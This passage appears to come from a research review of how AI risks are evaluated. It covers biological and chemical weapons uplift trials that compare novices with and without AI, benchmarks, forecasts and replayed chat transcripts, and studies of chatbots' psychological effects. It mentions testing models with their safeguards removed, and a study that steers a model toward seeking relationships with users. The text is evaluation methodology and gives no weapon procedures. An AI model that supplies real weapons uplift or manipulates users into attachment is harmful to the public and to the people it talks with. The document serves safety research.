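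Researchers can check whether an explanation is accurate or a warning appears at the right time without recruiting participants. But they need participants to find out whether the explanation or warning helps people tell right advice from wrong, because the same explanation can make people more likely to accept both. Wang and Hu's test of reliance showed that simulated users are not yet a good substitute for real ones.

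Such tests will need more human decisions as AI improves, because overreliance can only occur when the AI is wrong. The lung pathology model was wrong in 2.3% of observations, so researchers would need about 4,400 decisions to see how people respond to 100 of its natural errors. Researchers can save time by planting errors, but people who see frequent mistakes may become more careful than they would be with a system that is nearly always right. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than a highly capable model's own errors, which Ibrahim and colleagues expect to become more convincing.

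## Trials of AI help with biological and chemical weapons tasks

The worry is that AI will help people make biological and chemical weapons. Leading models outscore most experts on written biology tests, but someone who wants to make a dangerous virus also has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the laboratory work by hand.

An uplift trial measures how much AI helps by comparing a group that has the internet with a group that has the internet and AI. The control group gets the internet because a real attacker would have it. If the control group had no information at all, the trial would make the chatbot look more dangerous than it is, because it would count instructions that participants could have found with a search engine as help from the chatbot.

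Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, so researchers choose a harmless task that requires similar skills. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that the task must stay safe when people make mistakes, because novices often will. They would rule out materials that become hazardous when mixed, even if the method never calls for mixing them. The task should also resemble a step that a real attacker would take, using equipment the attacker could plausibly have. These aims conflict because safer tasks usually resemble a real attacker's work less closely.

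### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

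The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. After everyone took a four-hour course on using AI, the researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured how much the models could help, but it provides little evidence of how well developers' safeguards would have blocked that help.

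The five tasks were handling tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus were the core tasks, because someone making a virus from its genetic sequence would need all three skills. The virus was safe and could not reproduce by itself. Active Site notes that it is generally considered simpler to make than influenza, so a novice who produced it might still fail with something more dangerous.

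Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but almost no guidance. The researchers told them what to achieve, but participants had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

Participants knew whether they had AI, but the people who assessed their work did not. Two couriers, who took no part in the assessment or analysis, collected samples labelled with secret codes and mixed the two groups' samples together. The researchers preregistered the trial and wrote their analysis code before they learned who had been in which group.

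| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did no better on the main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks. Forecasters had expected a much larger effect.

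The strongest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. The p-value was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off, but it came from a one-sided test, which can detect only a difference in AI's favour. A two-sided test would have given a p-value about twice as large. People with AI also succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. Excluding people who missed sessions can bias the comparison, because those who remain may differ between the groups. The bias is probably small, since the researchers excluded 13 people from one group and 12 from the other, but this was also one of several comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely.

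Judging from participants' chat logs, AI may have helped more with growing cells than with assembling DNA because growing cells mostly requires careful procedure, and the models gave usable step-by-step instructions, whereas assembling DNA requires exact sequences and the right materials, which the models often got wrong. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but asked for the correct ones about as often. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

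### Nine people who finished

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its completion rate would have been 7.8% and AI would have looked slightly helpful. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting novices' chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

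Hong and colleagues expected many more people to finish the tasks. They assumed that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, and by Lehr's rule a trial needs about 70 people per group to detect a gap that large. But the tasks proved much harder than pilot tests and expert advice had suggested. When only 6.6% finish without AI, detecting a doubling to 13.2% takes about 320 people per group. The researchers calculate that, with their group sizes, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

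The main result is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect. To get a more precise estimate, the researchers fitted one model to all five tasks. They treated AI's effects on different tasks as related, so that data from each task help to estimate the effect on the others, and they allowed for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this type, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices can do a task with the internet alone, this would mean that about 14% can do it with AI, with an interval from about 7% to 26%.

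Models from mid-2025 probably did not triple the average novice's chance of succeeding at such a task, but they may have doubled it or had no effect. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. The researchers did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a preregistered one with the same result.

The trial also measured how far people got before they failed. The four tasks after pipetting were divided into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the final one of assembling DNA. These steps aren't separate pieces of evidence, because someone who fails an early step cannot complete the later ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to reappear at each step that follows. A second analysis avoids this problem by counting only how far each person got. Depending on the task, it gives a probability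 of 81% to 96% that AI helped people get further.

How much that progress matters depends on what would have happened after the eighth week. Participants could not study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help, whereas a determined attacker could do both and take longer than eight weeks. But Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would have to find equipment and materials without attracting attention, and the trial did not test whether AI makes that easier.

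Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. They may underestimate it if people need months to learn to use a model well, or if other developers later build tools that make models more useful. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But neither uploading more images nor using the models more predicted success at growing cells.

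Novices seem to gain far more from AI on digital tasks than on laboratory tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites a trial with eight sets of digital biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Accuracy on digital tasks and completion of laboratory tasks are different measures, so 4.16 and 1.42 can be compared only roughly. The difference is consistent with the trial at Active Site, where the models helped people more with starting tasks than with finishing them.

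### A pilot with ten people

Romero-Severson and colleagues had already run a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. They recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model from 2024.

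On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without completed every step. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, and tests found the protein in samples from three people with AI and two without. With five people in each group, a difference would have to be at least four people to be statistically significant. The researchers offered expert help to anyone who got stuck, so more people in both groups probably finished than would have on their own.

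The pilot was more useful for what the researchers observed. In an early version, participants talked to a form of ChatGPT that could see and hear, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. ChatGPT o1 didn't have this problem, but people complained that its long answers slowed the work down. The researchers conclude that future studies should record in detail how people use AI and should not rely on tests of statistical significance. A success rate alone would not have revealed the mistaken instructions about the red button. But a developer deciding whether to restrict a model also needs to know how large the uplift is, and observing ten people can't show that.

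They also recommend choosing tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, since AI can't raise the success rate much if most of the control group succeeds. The Active Site trial shows the opposite problem, where hardly anyone finishes even with AI, leaving too few successes to compare. Ideally, people would fail the task without AI and often complete it with AI, but researchers can't be sure of finding such a task until they know roughly how much AI helps. Both teams' answer is to measure parts of the task as well as the whole. Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and suggest letting people attempt each part even if they failed the one before, which would also keep an early lead from carrying over to every later step.

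### Developers' own trials

Developers report some trials in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. These trials usually test written plans. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. By Lehr's rule, a trial with nine people per group can reliably detect only effects of at least about 1.3 standard deviations. As of July 2025, the institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

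Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two more uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biological scenarios. An unofficial summary of the card, *Section 2*, gives results for the virology trial. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical mistakes, and those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Average scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. This difference is much larger than the one Active Site found in the lab, though the models were newer.

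More recent cards rely more on experts' opinions. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold, as a precaution, and judges that it has not reached the higher one.

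Some of the evidence comes from experts who tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated how useful it was. The biologists gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. In another exercise, five teams, each made up of a biologist and a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best microbiologist's team beat one of the plant disease specialists' teams on every measure.

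Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. The card for its successor, Mythos 5.2, has similar figures, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5.

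These figures are opinions about what would have happened without AI, because there was no control group to measure it. The Active Site trial suggests that such opinions may be unreliable. Between its second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more confident that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less confident that it was helping. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the higher threshold, but asks what result would have put it above. He also doubts that these methods will give advance warning of a model that overcomes the current weaknesses.

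OpenAI's evidence also relies partly on expert judgement. OpenAI treats the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a category in its own safety framework. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model gave experts "meaningful" uplift on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, but that people still had to make up for its poor judgement. AI CERTs describes an earlier trial with a control group, in which 50 experts and 50 students worked on biological threat questions using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25.

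There is much less evidence on chemical weapons. Anthropic had two chemical weapons experts probe Mythos Preview and three rate Mythos 5.1. Two of the three found Mythos 5.1's help comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a zero, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches. Three ratings that far apart are a poor guide to what a larger panel would find, and they don't measure whether someone could carry out the plans. A trial could use harmless chemistry as a stand-in, and Active Site lists chemical synthesis among the skills its method could extend to.

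### What puts these trials under strain

Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with practitioners. Six of the studies were mainly about biology, and seven tried to assess what an attacker might achieve with AI. The practitioners described several problems, beyond small groups, that are worse in AI trials than in most other trials.

Models change while a trial is running. If everyone in the AI group gets a new version on the same day, the comparison with the control group stays fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing set of models. If some people get it before others, even the comparison within the AI group becomes unclear. Active Site gave everyone in the AI group GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Its result therefore reflects access to the best models of that summer and can't be attributed to any one of them. Practitioners would like developers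 to keep a fixed version available until a trial ends, which outside researchers can't arrange themselves.

People in control groups can easily get access to AI. Active Site blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search results, and gave participants laptops and phones to use only during sessions. In the exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control group still admitted they had occasionally used AI for help. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Other researchers offer an amnesty at the end of a study, so that people can admit to cheating without losing their pay.

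As AI spreads, it also becomes harder to decide which AI, if any, the control group should have. Comparison with a group that has no AI shows the total effect of AI, but fewer and fewer people go without it. Comparison with a group using last year's model shows what the new model adds, which is closer to what a developer wants to know when deciding whether to release it. But small additions accumulate. Suppose each of ten releases makes novices 10% more likely to succeed than the one before. No single increase would look alarming, and most trials would be too small to detect it. Yet the tenth model would make novices about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as they were before the first.

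People also differ greatly in how well they use AI, and they improve over time. During the Active Site trial, participants exchanged anywhere from almost no text to more than a million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) with the models. Researchers can account for these differences by training everyone beforehand or by recruiting equal numbers of skilled and unskilled users for each group. Neither method shows how well people will use the same model after a few more years of practice, which safety decisions often depend on.

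Finally, much of the work is secret. Three of the 16 studies will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons, and only one of the 16 practitioners worked at an AI company. Some secrecy is sensible, because a full account of where novices failed and what got them past it could help an attacker. But developers' cards often leave out harmless details too. One practitioner complained that it can be impossible to tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they answered multiple-choice questions or wrote a plan. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a difference between two cards' results comes from the models or from the tests.

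### Whether novices are the right people to study

A more basic objection is that these trials study the wrong people. A novice has to get through so many difficult steps that even doubling the chance of success may leave it close to zero. A trained biologist can already do most of those steps and may need help with only one or two. On this view, experts with AI will become dangerous first, and a trial that finds little uplift for undergraduates is falsely reassuring.

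Several findings support the idea that AI helps people more when they already know the subject. GPT-4 helped the experts more than the students. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's testers of Mythos 5.1 saw that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. The Active Site trial supports the idea less clearly. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI was more helpful for growing cells when participants had more biology experience, but their participants had so little experience that the trial could hardly have shown such an effect.

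Novices are still worth studying because there are so many of them. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI warned its models could soon bring about "novice uplift" by helping people with little scientific background develop weapons. If AI raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% for 1,000 novices who try to make a weapon, and from 20% to 30% for ten experts who try, each change would add one expected success. Whether novices or experts matter more therefore depends on how many people in each group would try, which no uplift trial can measure.

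Novice trials also show how much beginners can do in a laboratory with only the internet, a baseline that expert trials cannot provide. Specialists disagreed about this before the Active Site trial, which found that more than half of beginners could keep human cells growing, a skill people usually learn from a mentor, but hardly any could complete the whole sequence. Knowing this baseline will make it easier to interpret a future trial that finds, for example, uplift of 15 percentage points.

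Trials with novices cannot show whether a model has reached Anthropic's higher threshold, which is the question the company is now least certain about. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. The company thought that a version without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

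Trials are harder to run with experts, who are scarce and whose time is expensive, so researchers often use substitutes. One practitioner recruited law students in place of lawyers. To detect an effect of half a standard deviation, a trial needs 64 people per group, or 128 in all, and some of the specialties that matter most may not have 128 experts willing to take part. If the trial measures the work of teams, it needs 128 teams.

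Success is also harder to define in expert trials. Hong and colleagues could count living cells and compare DNA with a known sequence, because every task had a right answer. When an expert designs something new, there is no known answer to compare it with. Graders may disagree about whether an untested idea would work, and researchers can't test a dangerous one to find out. Even an unsuccessful trial could produce plans that help an attacker, so expert trials need much stricter oversight than a trial in which undergraduates learn to grow cells. Righetti thinks researchers can overcome these problems but should start piloting expert trials now, because they will need several attempts to get the methods right.

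## Benchmarks, forecasts and replayed transcripts as substitutes for an uplift trial

Developers release new models faster than researchers can repeat an eight-week laboratory trial, so decisions about those models usually rest on quicker proxies. The Active Site trial is a rare chance to check these proxies against what people did in a laboratory. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests treating safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims those measurements support.

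### Testing the model alone

The cheapest proxy is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers put to a model without involving a novice. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks about practical problems in virology experiments. Each question comes with several statements, and the model must identify exactly which are true. METR reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

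Novices in the Active Site trial could use o3 and other models of its generation, but they completed the three core tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet. A model could outscore every virologist on a benchmark and still provide no uplift if novices could find the same answers online or couldn't use them.

A model could also double the experts' score on this test and still get more than half the questions wrong. Experts averaged only 22% in a study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

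Hong and colleagues add that experts write the benchmark questions, using technical terms that novices may not know. SecureBio, which builds biology benchmarks itself, also warns in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that measuring the model alone can mislead, and it calls controlled uplift studies "essential".

Comparisons with experts have also become less useful as models have improved. A pre-release model that SecureBio tested in April 2026 beat every expert's score on its question-and-answer benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that all the publicly described biorisk benchmarks had quickly saturated, including those designed to measure practical laboratory skills. Models' scores had come too close to the maximum to distinguish one model from another.

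Researchers can find out which questions still distinguish between models by using item response theory, a method from educational testing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains that it estimates the ability of each test taker together with the difficulty and informativeness of each question. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

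Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. An answer provides information about ability in proportion to $P(1-P)$, which is largest when the model has an even chance of being right. When the model has a 99% chance, the answer provides about a twenty-fifth as much information.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND applied this method in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They found that many tasks were no longer informative, but some hard ones still distinguished between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. Such gains are a better warning sign than a rising average score, which may reflect progress on questions of little importance.

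However, a question can separate models very well without helping to predict what novices will achieve with them. The idea that the hard tasks matter for real-world risk is still a theory. Researchers could test it by giving novices either a model that passes those tasks or one that fails them, but that would be another uplift trial.

### Testing people at a computer

A computer-only trial tests real people but involves no laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten had mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as film or English literature, and alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single coding task under one of these conditions. The longest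 task took up to 13 hours.

Participants in the AI condition could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. All three were also available in the Active Site trial, so a difference in model generation cannot explain why the two studies had such different results.

With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high, after adjustment for differences between people and tasks. The headline figure of 4.16 seems to be an odds ratio, which is somewhat larger because it compares odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, and even the low end would be a substantial effect.

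Novices with AI also did better than experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the virology test, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. But the novices could spend up to 90 minutes on each question, while the experts had only 15 to 30. The result therefore shows that novices with AI can match experts who have much less time.

In the study, novices using the models also scored lower on a test of molecular biology than the models did alone (25% against 49%), a loss that a benchmark of the models cannot detect. Bean and colleagues found the same kind of loss when members of the public asked chatbots about symptoms. The novices did beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, by 28% to 21%. But that comparison rests on 18 questions with one participant each, and a few participants found questions from the exam posted online.

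Zhang and colleagues suspect that the uplift came mainly from AI's help in finding information. In one long virology problem, they gave everyone the scientific paper it was based on, so nobody needed that help. People with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%, not a significant difference. The explanation is plausible, but only about 15 people did the task, and the instructions left out a section that the grading scheme required.

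### What the missing laboratory changes

A computer task ends when the participant submits an answer. In a laboratory, people have to put the answer into practice by hand, keep living material healthy for days, and decide whether a failure came from the plan or from their own technique. They also have to get a whole series of steps right, because a wrong decision early in an experiment can waste everything that follows.

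When participants in the computer study said they were 100% sure of their answers, they scored about 45% on average with AI and 35% without it. Misplaced confidence also matters more in a laboratory, where people act on such answers and may spend days on a bad one before they question it.

Novices' poor practical skills probably don't explain the whole difference between the two studies. If AI raises the share of people with a good plan from 5% to 17%, and a third of the people with a good plan can carry it out, success rises from 1.7% to 5.7%. The gap between the groups shrinks from 12 percentage points to 4, but the ratio stays the same, as long as those with good plans are equally skilled in both groups.

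The ratio was also smaller in the Active Site trial, where the pooled estimate for a typical laboratory task was 1.42, with an interval that reached only 2.62. So either the control group found good plans without AI, or AI gave worse advice on these tasks than on the benchmarks, and there is some evidence for both. The control group had eight weeks and unlimited attempts to catch up, and the models often recommended the wrong materials for the DNA assembly task.

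### Asking forecasters

In principle, forecasters can account for all these obstacles because they know that laboratory work is hard. A forecast requires no new participants and takes little time, but it measures only what the forecasters believe.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of 77 people, who predicted the share of each group that would complete all three core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions. The table gives each group's median forecast:

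| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | between 8% and 30% | between 16% and 40% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Observed in the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts for people with AI were clearly too high. Only four of 77 people finished, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, so chance cannot easily explain the gap between this result and the forecast of 27%, or even the superforecasters' 16%. The forecasts for the internet group, 8% and 12%, were better. Five of 76 people finished, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, and both forecasts fall within that range.

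The trial is much weaker evidence against the forecasters' view of how much AI helps relative to the internet. Their forecasts of 27% with AI and 12% with the internet give a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters were wrong about how many people would finish with AI, but they may still have been right that it roughly doubles a novice's chances.

Virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst forecasts. They greatly overestimated novices in general, yet they expected AI to raise completion by only a third, almost exactly Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the core tasks (a ratio of 1.32). With 17 virologists and one trial, neither result is strong evidence of how well virologists forecast. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, although the groups kept the same order in more than three quarters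 of the samples the researchers redrew from the data.

The forecasts could have been more useful before the trial than after it, but Active Site first contacted the institute in August 2025, the trial's last month. By Lehr's rule, detecting a rise from 8% to 16% takes about 260 people per group, more than three times as many as the trial had. With a survey a few months earlier, the researchers might have realized that their trial was too small, or chosen easier tasks.

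Forecasters can also estimate how much the trial's result matters for public safety, which the trial itself does not measure. The institute asked for the probability that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

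These revisions are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but by then forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, so their agreement is only partly a response to evidence.

The institute also asked how the estimates would change if a repeat of the trial found 25% completion with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A developer could use such answers to decide in advance how to respond to each possible result. But they are hard to check, because an outbreak will most likely not happen whether its probability is 0.3% or 0.7%.

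Parry and colleagues report a median forecast of 7% completion with AI for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% for 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran only from 6% to 7.5%. The forecasters seem to have moved their estimates close to the last known result. If the 2025 models failed people in ways that newer models do not, 7% could be much too low.

### Rereading the participants' conversations

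The Active Site trial kept the participants' conversations with AI, along with their laboratory notebooks. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND used these to look for the point at which people had failed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) describe the results in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

In the DNA assembly task, participants had to choose materials from a list and decide on a method before doing anything by hand. They could do this planning entirely at a computer. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to complete the task, so it looked as if most people had a good plan but lacked the skill to carry it out.

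The new analysis showed that many of the 56 had requested several possible materials, with the right ones somewhere among them. A request like that is a poor proxy for knowing what to use. The researchers therefore checked the notebooks to see what people had used in their final attempt:

| AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in the final attempt | 33 |
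| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Only 29 people reached the hands-on step with a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. On the original count, the success rate would have been 12 of 56 (21%). Bad advice from the models therefore caused some of the failures that seemed to come from a lack of manual skill.

Tacit knowledge is the practical know-how that people usually acquire by doing laboratory work. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience to keep people from causing harm. The recount partly supports them, since better advice could have got more people past the planning stage. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so know-how mattered too.

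The 41% is also probably too high for everyone else. People who found a workable plan may have been more careful or more able than the others, which might also have helped them with the hands-on work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have succeeded with the right plan.

### Replaying the prompts on newer models

Researchers can also use saved conversations to test newer models, by sending a model a message that a participant wrote in 2025 and grading the reply. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes that 2025 models had made. The newer models also responded much better to poorly written prompts, which matters because novices write many of them and benchmarks contain few.

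Replaying the transcripts with a newer model updates the trial without repeating it. The trial already recorded what real novices asked, where their plans went wrong, and how often a workable plan led to success, so only the model's advice changes. Suppose a newer model had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI group, compared with the 16% who actually did and 18% of the internet group. If none of the additional people with workable plans had been able to do the hands-on work, the total would have stayed at 12. The replay can't show where between 12 and 25 the total would fall.

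A replayed transcript also becomes less realistic after the first new reply. Suppose a participant asked a vague question in 2025, received a confident wrong answer and then asked how to begin. A newer model might respond to the vague question by asking for more details. The participant's next recorded message wouldn't supply them, because it was a reply to the original answer. Researchers could have a simulated user continue the conversation, but they would then need to know whether real novices would have said the same things. Researchers also can't tell from the transcript whether the participant would have believed the better advice. Similarly, Velez and colleagues' replays did not predict who would be persuaded.

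Trials still need this kind of check, because findings about models go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Queen and Zou reran 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. The effect had largely disappeared for 44% of the findings and weakened for another 34%. Those that disappeared were mostly failures of ability, such as inventing references. Recommending the wrong materials is also a failure of ability. Findings about models' preferences and judgements lasted better.

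Queen and Zou could retest their findings by sending prompts to a model. Researchers can do the same for the half of an uplift trial that concerns the model's advice, but the other half requires new participants. Some of that work may not require a laboratory, because the planning part of the DNA assembly task takes place at a computer. Researchers could recruit new novices, give some of them a current model, and count how many produce a workable plan. This would show how people question the model and whether they follow its advice. Researchers would then need to estimate only the hands-on work from the 2025 trial.

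## Psychological harm to users

To find out whether someone is lonely or too attached to a chatbot, researchers mostly have to ask them. There is no test for this like the one that shows whether a novice produced the virus in a laboratory trial. The harm may also take months to develop, and other events, such as a breakup or a move to a new city, can cause it just as easily.

### What researchers ask

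Most studies measure one or more of the same four outcomes, including loneliness and socialising. Loneliness is the feeling of lacking companionship, usually measured with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which covers how often people feel left out or short of company. Socialising is actual contact with other people. The Lubben scale, for instance, covers how many relatives and friends someone hears from and could call on for help. A chatbot could reduce both loneliness and socialising by making an evening alone feel less lonely, which makes it easier to stay in.

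Emotional dependence means needing to use a chatbot to feel content and becoming distressed without it. Problematic use is use that people struggle to control or that gets in the way of work, sleep or relationships. Researchers usually measure both by combining answers to several questions, because a bad day can easily sway a single answer. The scores still depend on what people notice about themselves and are willing to admit.

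### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI measured all four outcomes in a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a companion paper, summarises the trial alongside an analysis of conversations on OpenAI's platform. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined a type of chatbot (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) with a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or about anything the participant liked). They asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day.

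The assigned conditions made little difference. The researchers first reported that people assigned a voice were slightly less lonely and dependent than those assigned text, though this advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot a lot. In a revised version, they found no significant effects of the conditions. With about 327 people using each form, the trial could reliably detect differences of about 0.22 standard deviations by Lehr's rule, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for starting scores. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not detect any effect on loneliness that all nine conditions shared.

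The result that attracted more attention was that people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the month, showed more problematic use, and socialised less with other people. But the researchers did not assign how much time people spent with it, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have used the chatbot more, or something else may have caused both. Someone who loses a job in the second week, for example, has more free time and more reason to be unhappy. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the month would not remove that problem.

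The same difficulty affects the claim that the advantage of voice shrank with heavy use. Random assignment made the text and voice groups similar overall, but the heavy users in each group could still differ. For example, sociable people might be more likely to use an expressive voice heavily, while people who prefer to be alone might be more likely to use text heavily. Any difference in outcomes between the two sets of heavy users would then partly reflect their personalities.

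### Varying how strongly a model seeks a relationship

A trial can avoid some of this difficulty by randomising the chatbot feature that researchers suspect of causing harm. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with the UK AI Security Institute in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a model tried to form a relationship with the user, through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, talk about itself and signs of interest in the user.

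To do so, they changed the model's internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms layer by layer before choosing its next word. Kirk and colleagues took thousands of pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They then trained a further list of numbers, called a steering vector, so that adding it at one layer made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. If $a$ is the activations, $v$ the steering vector and $\lambda$ the dose, the model continues its calculations with

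$$a' = a + \lambda v$$

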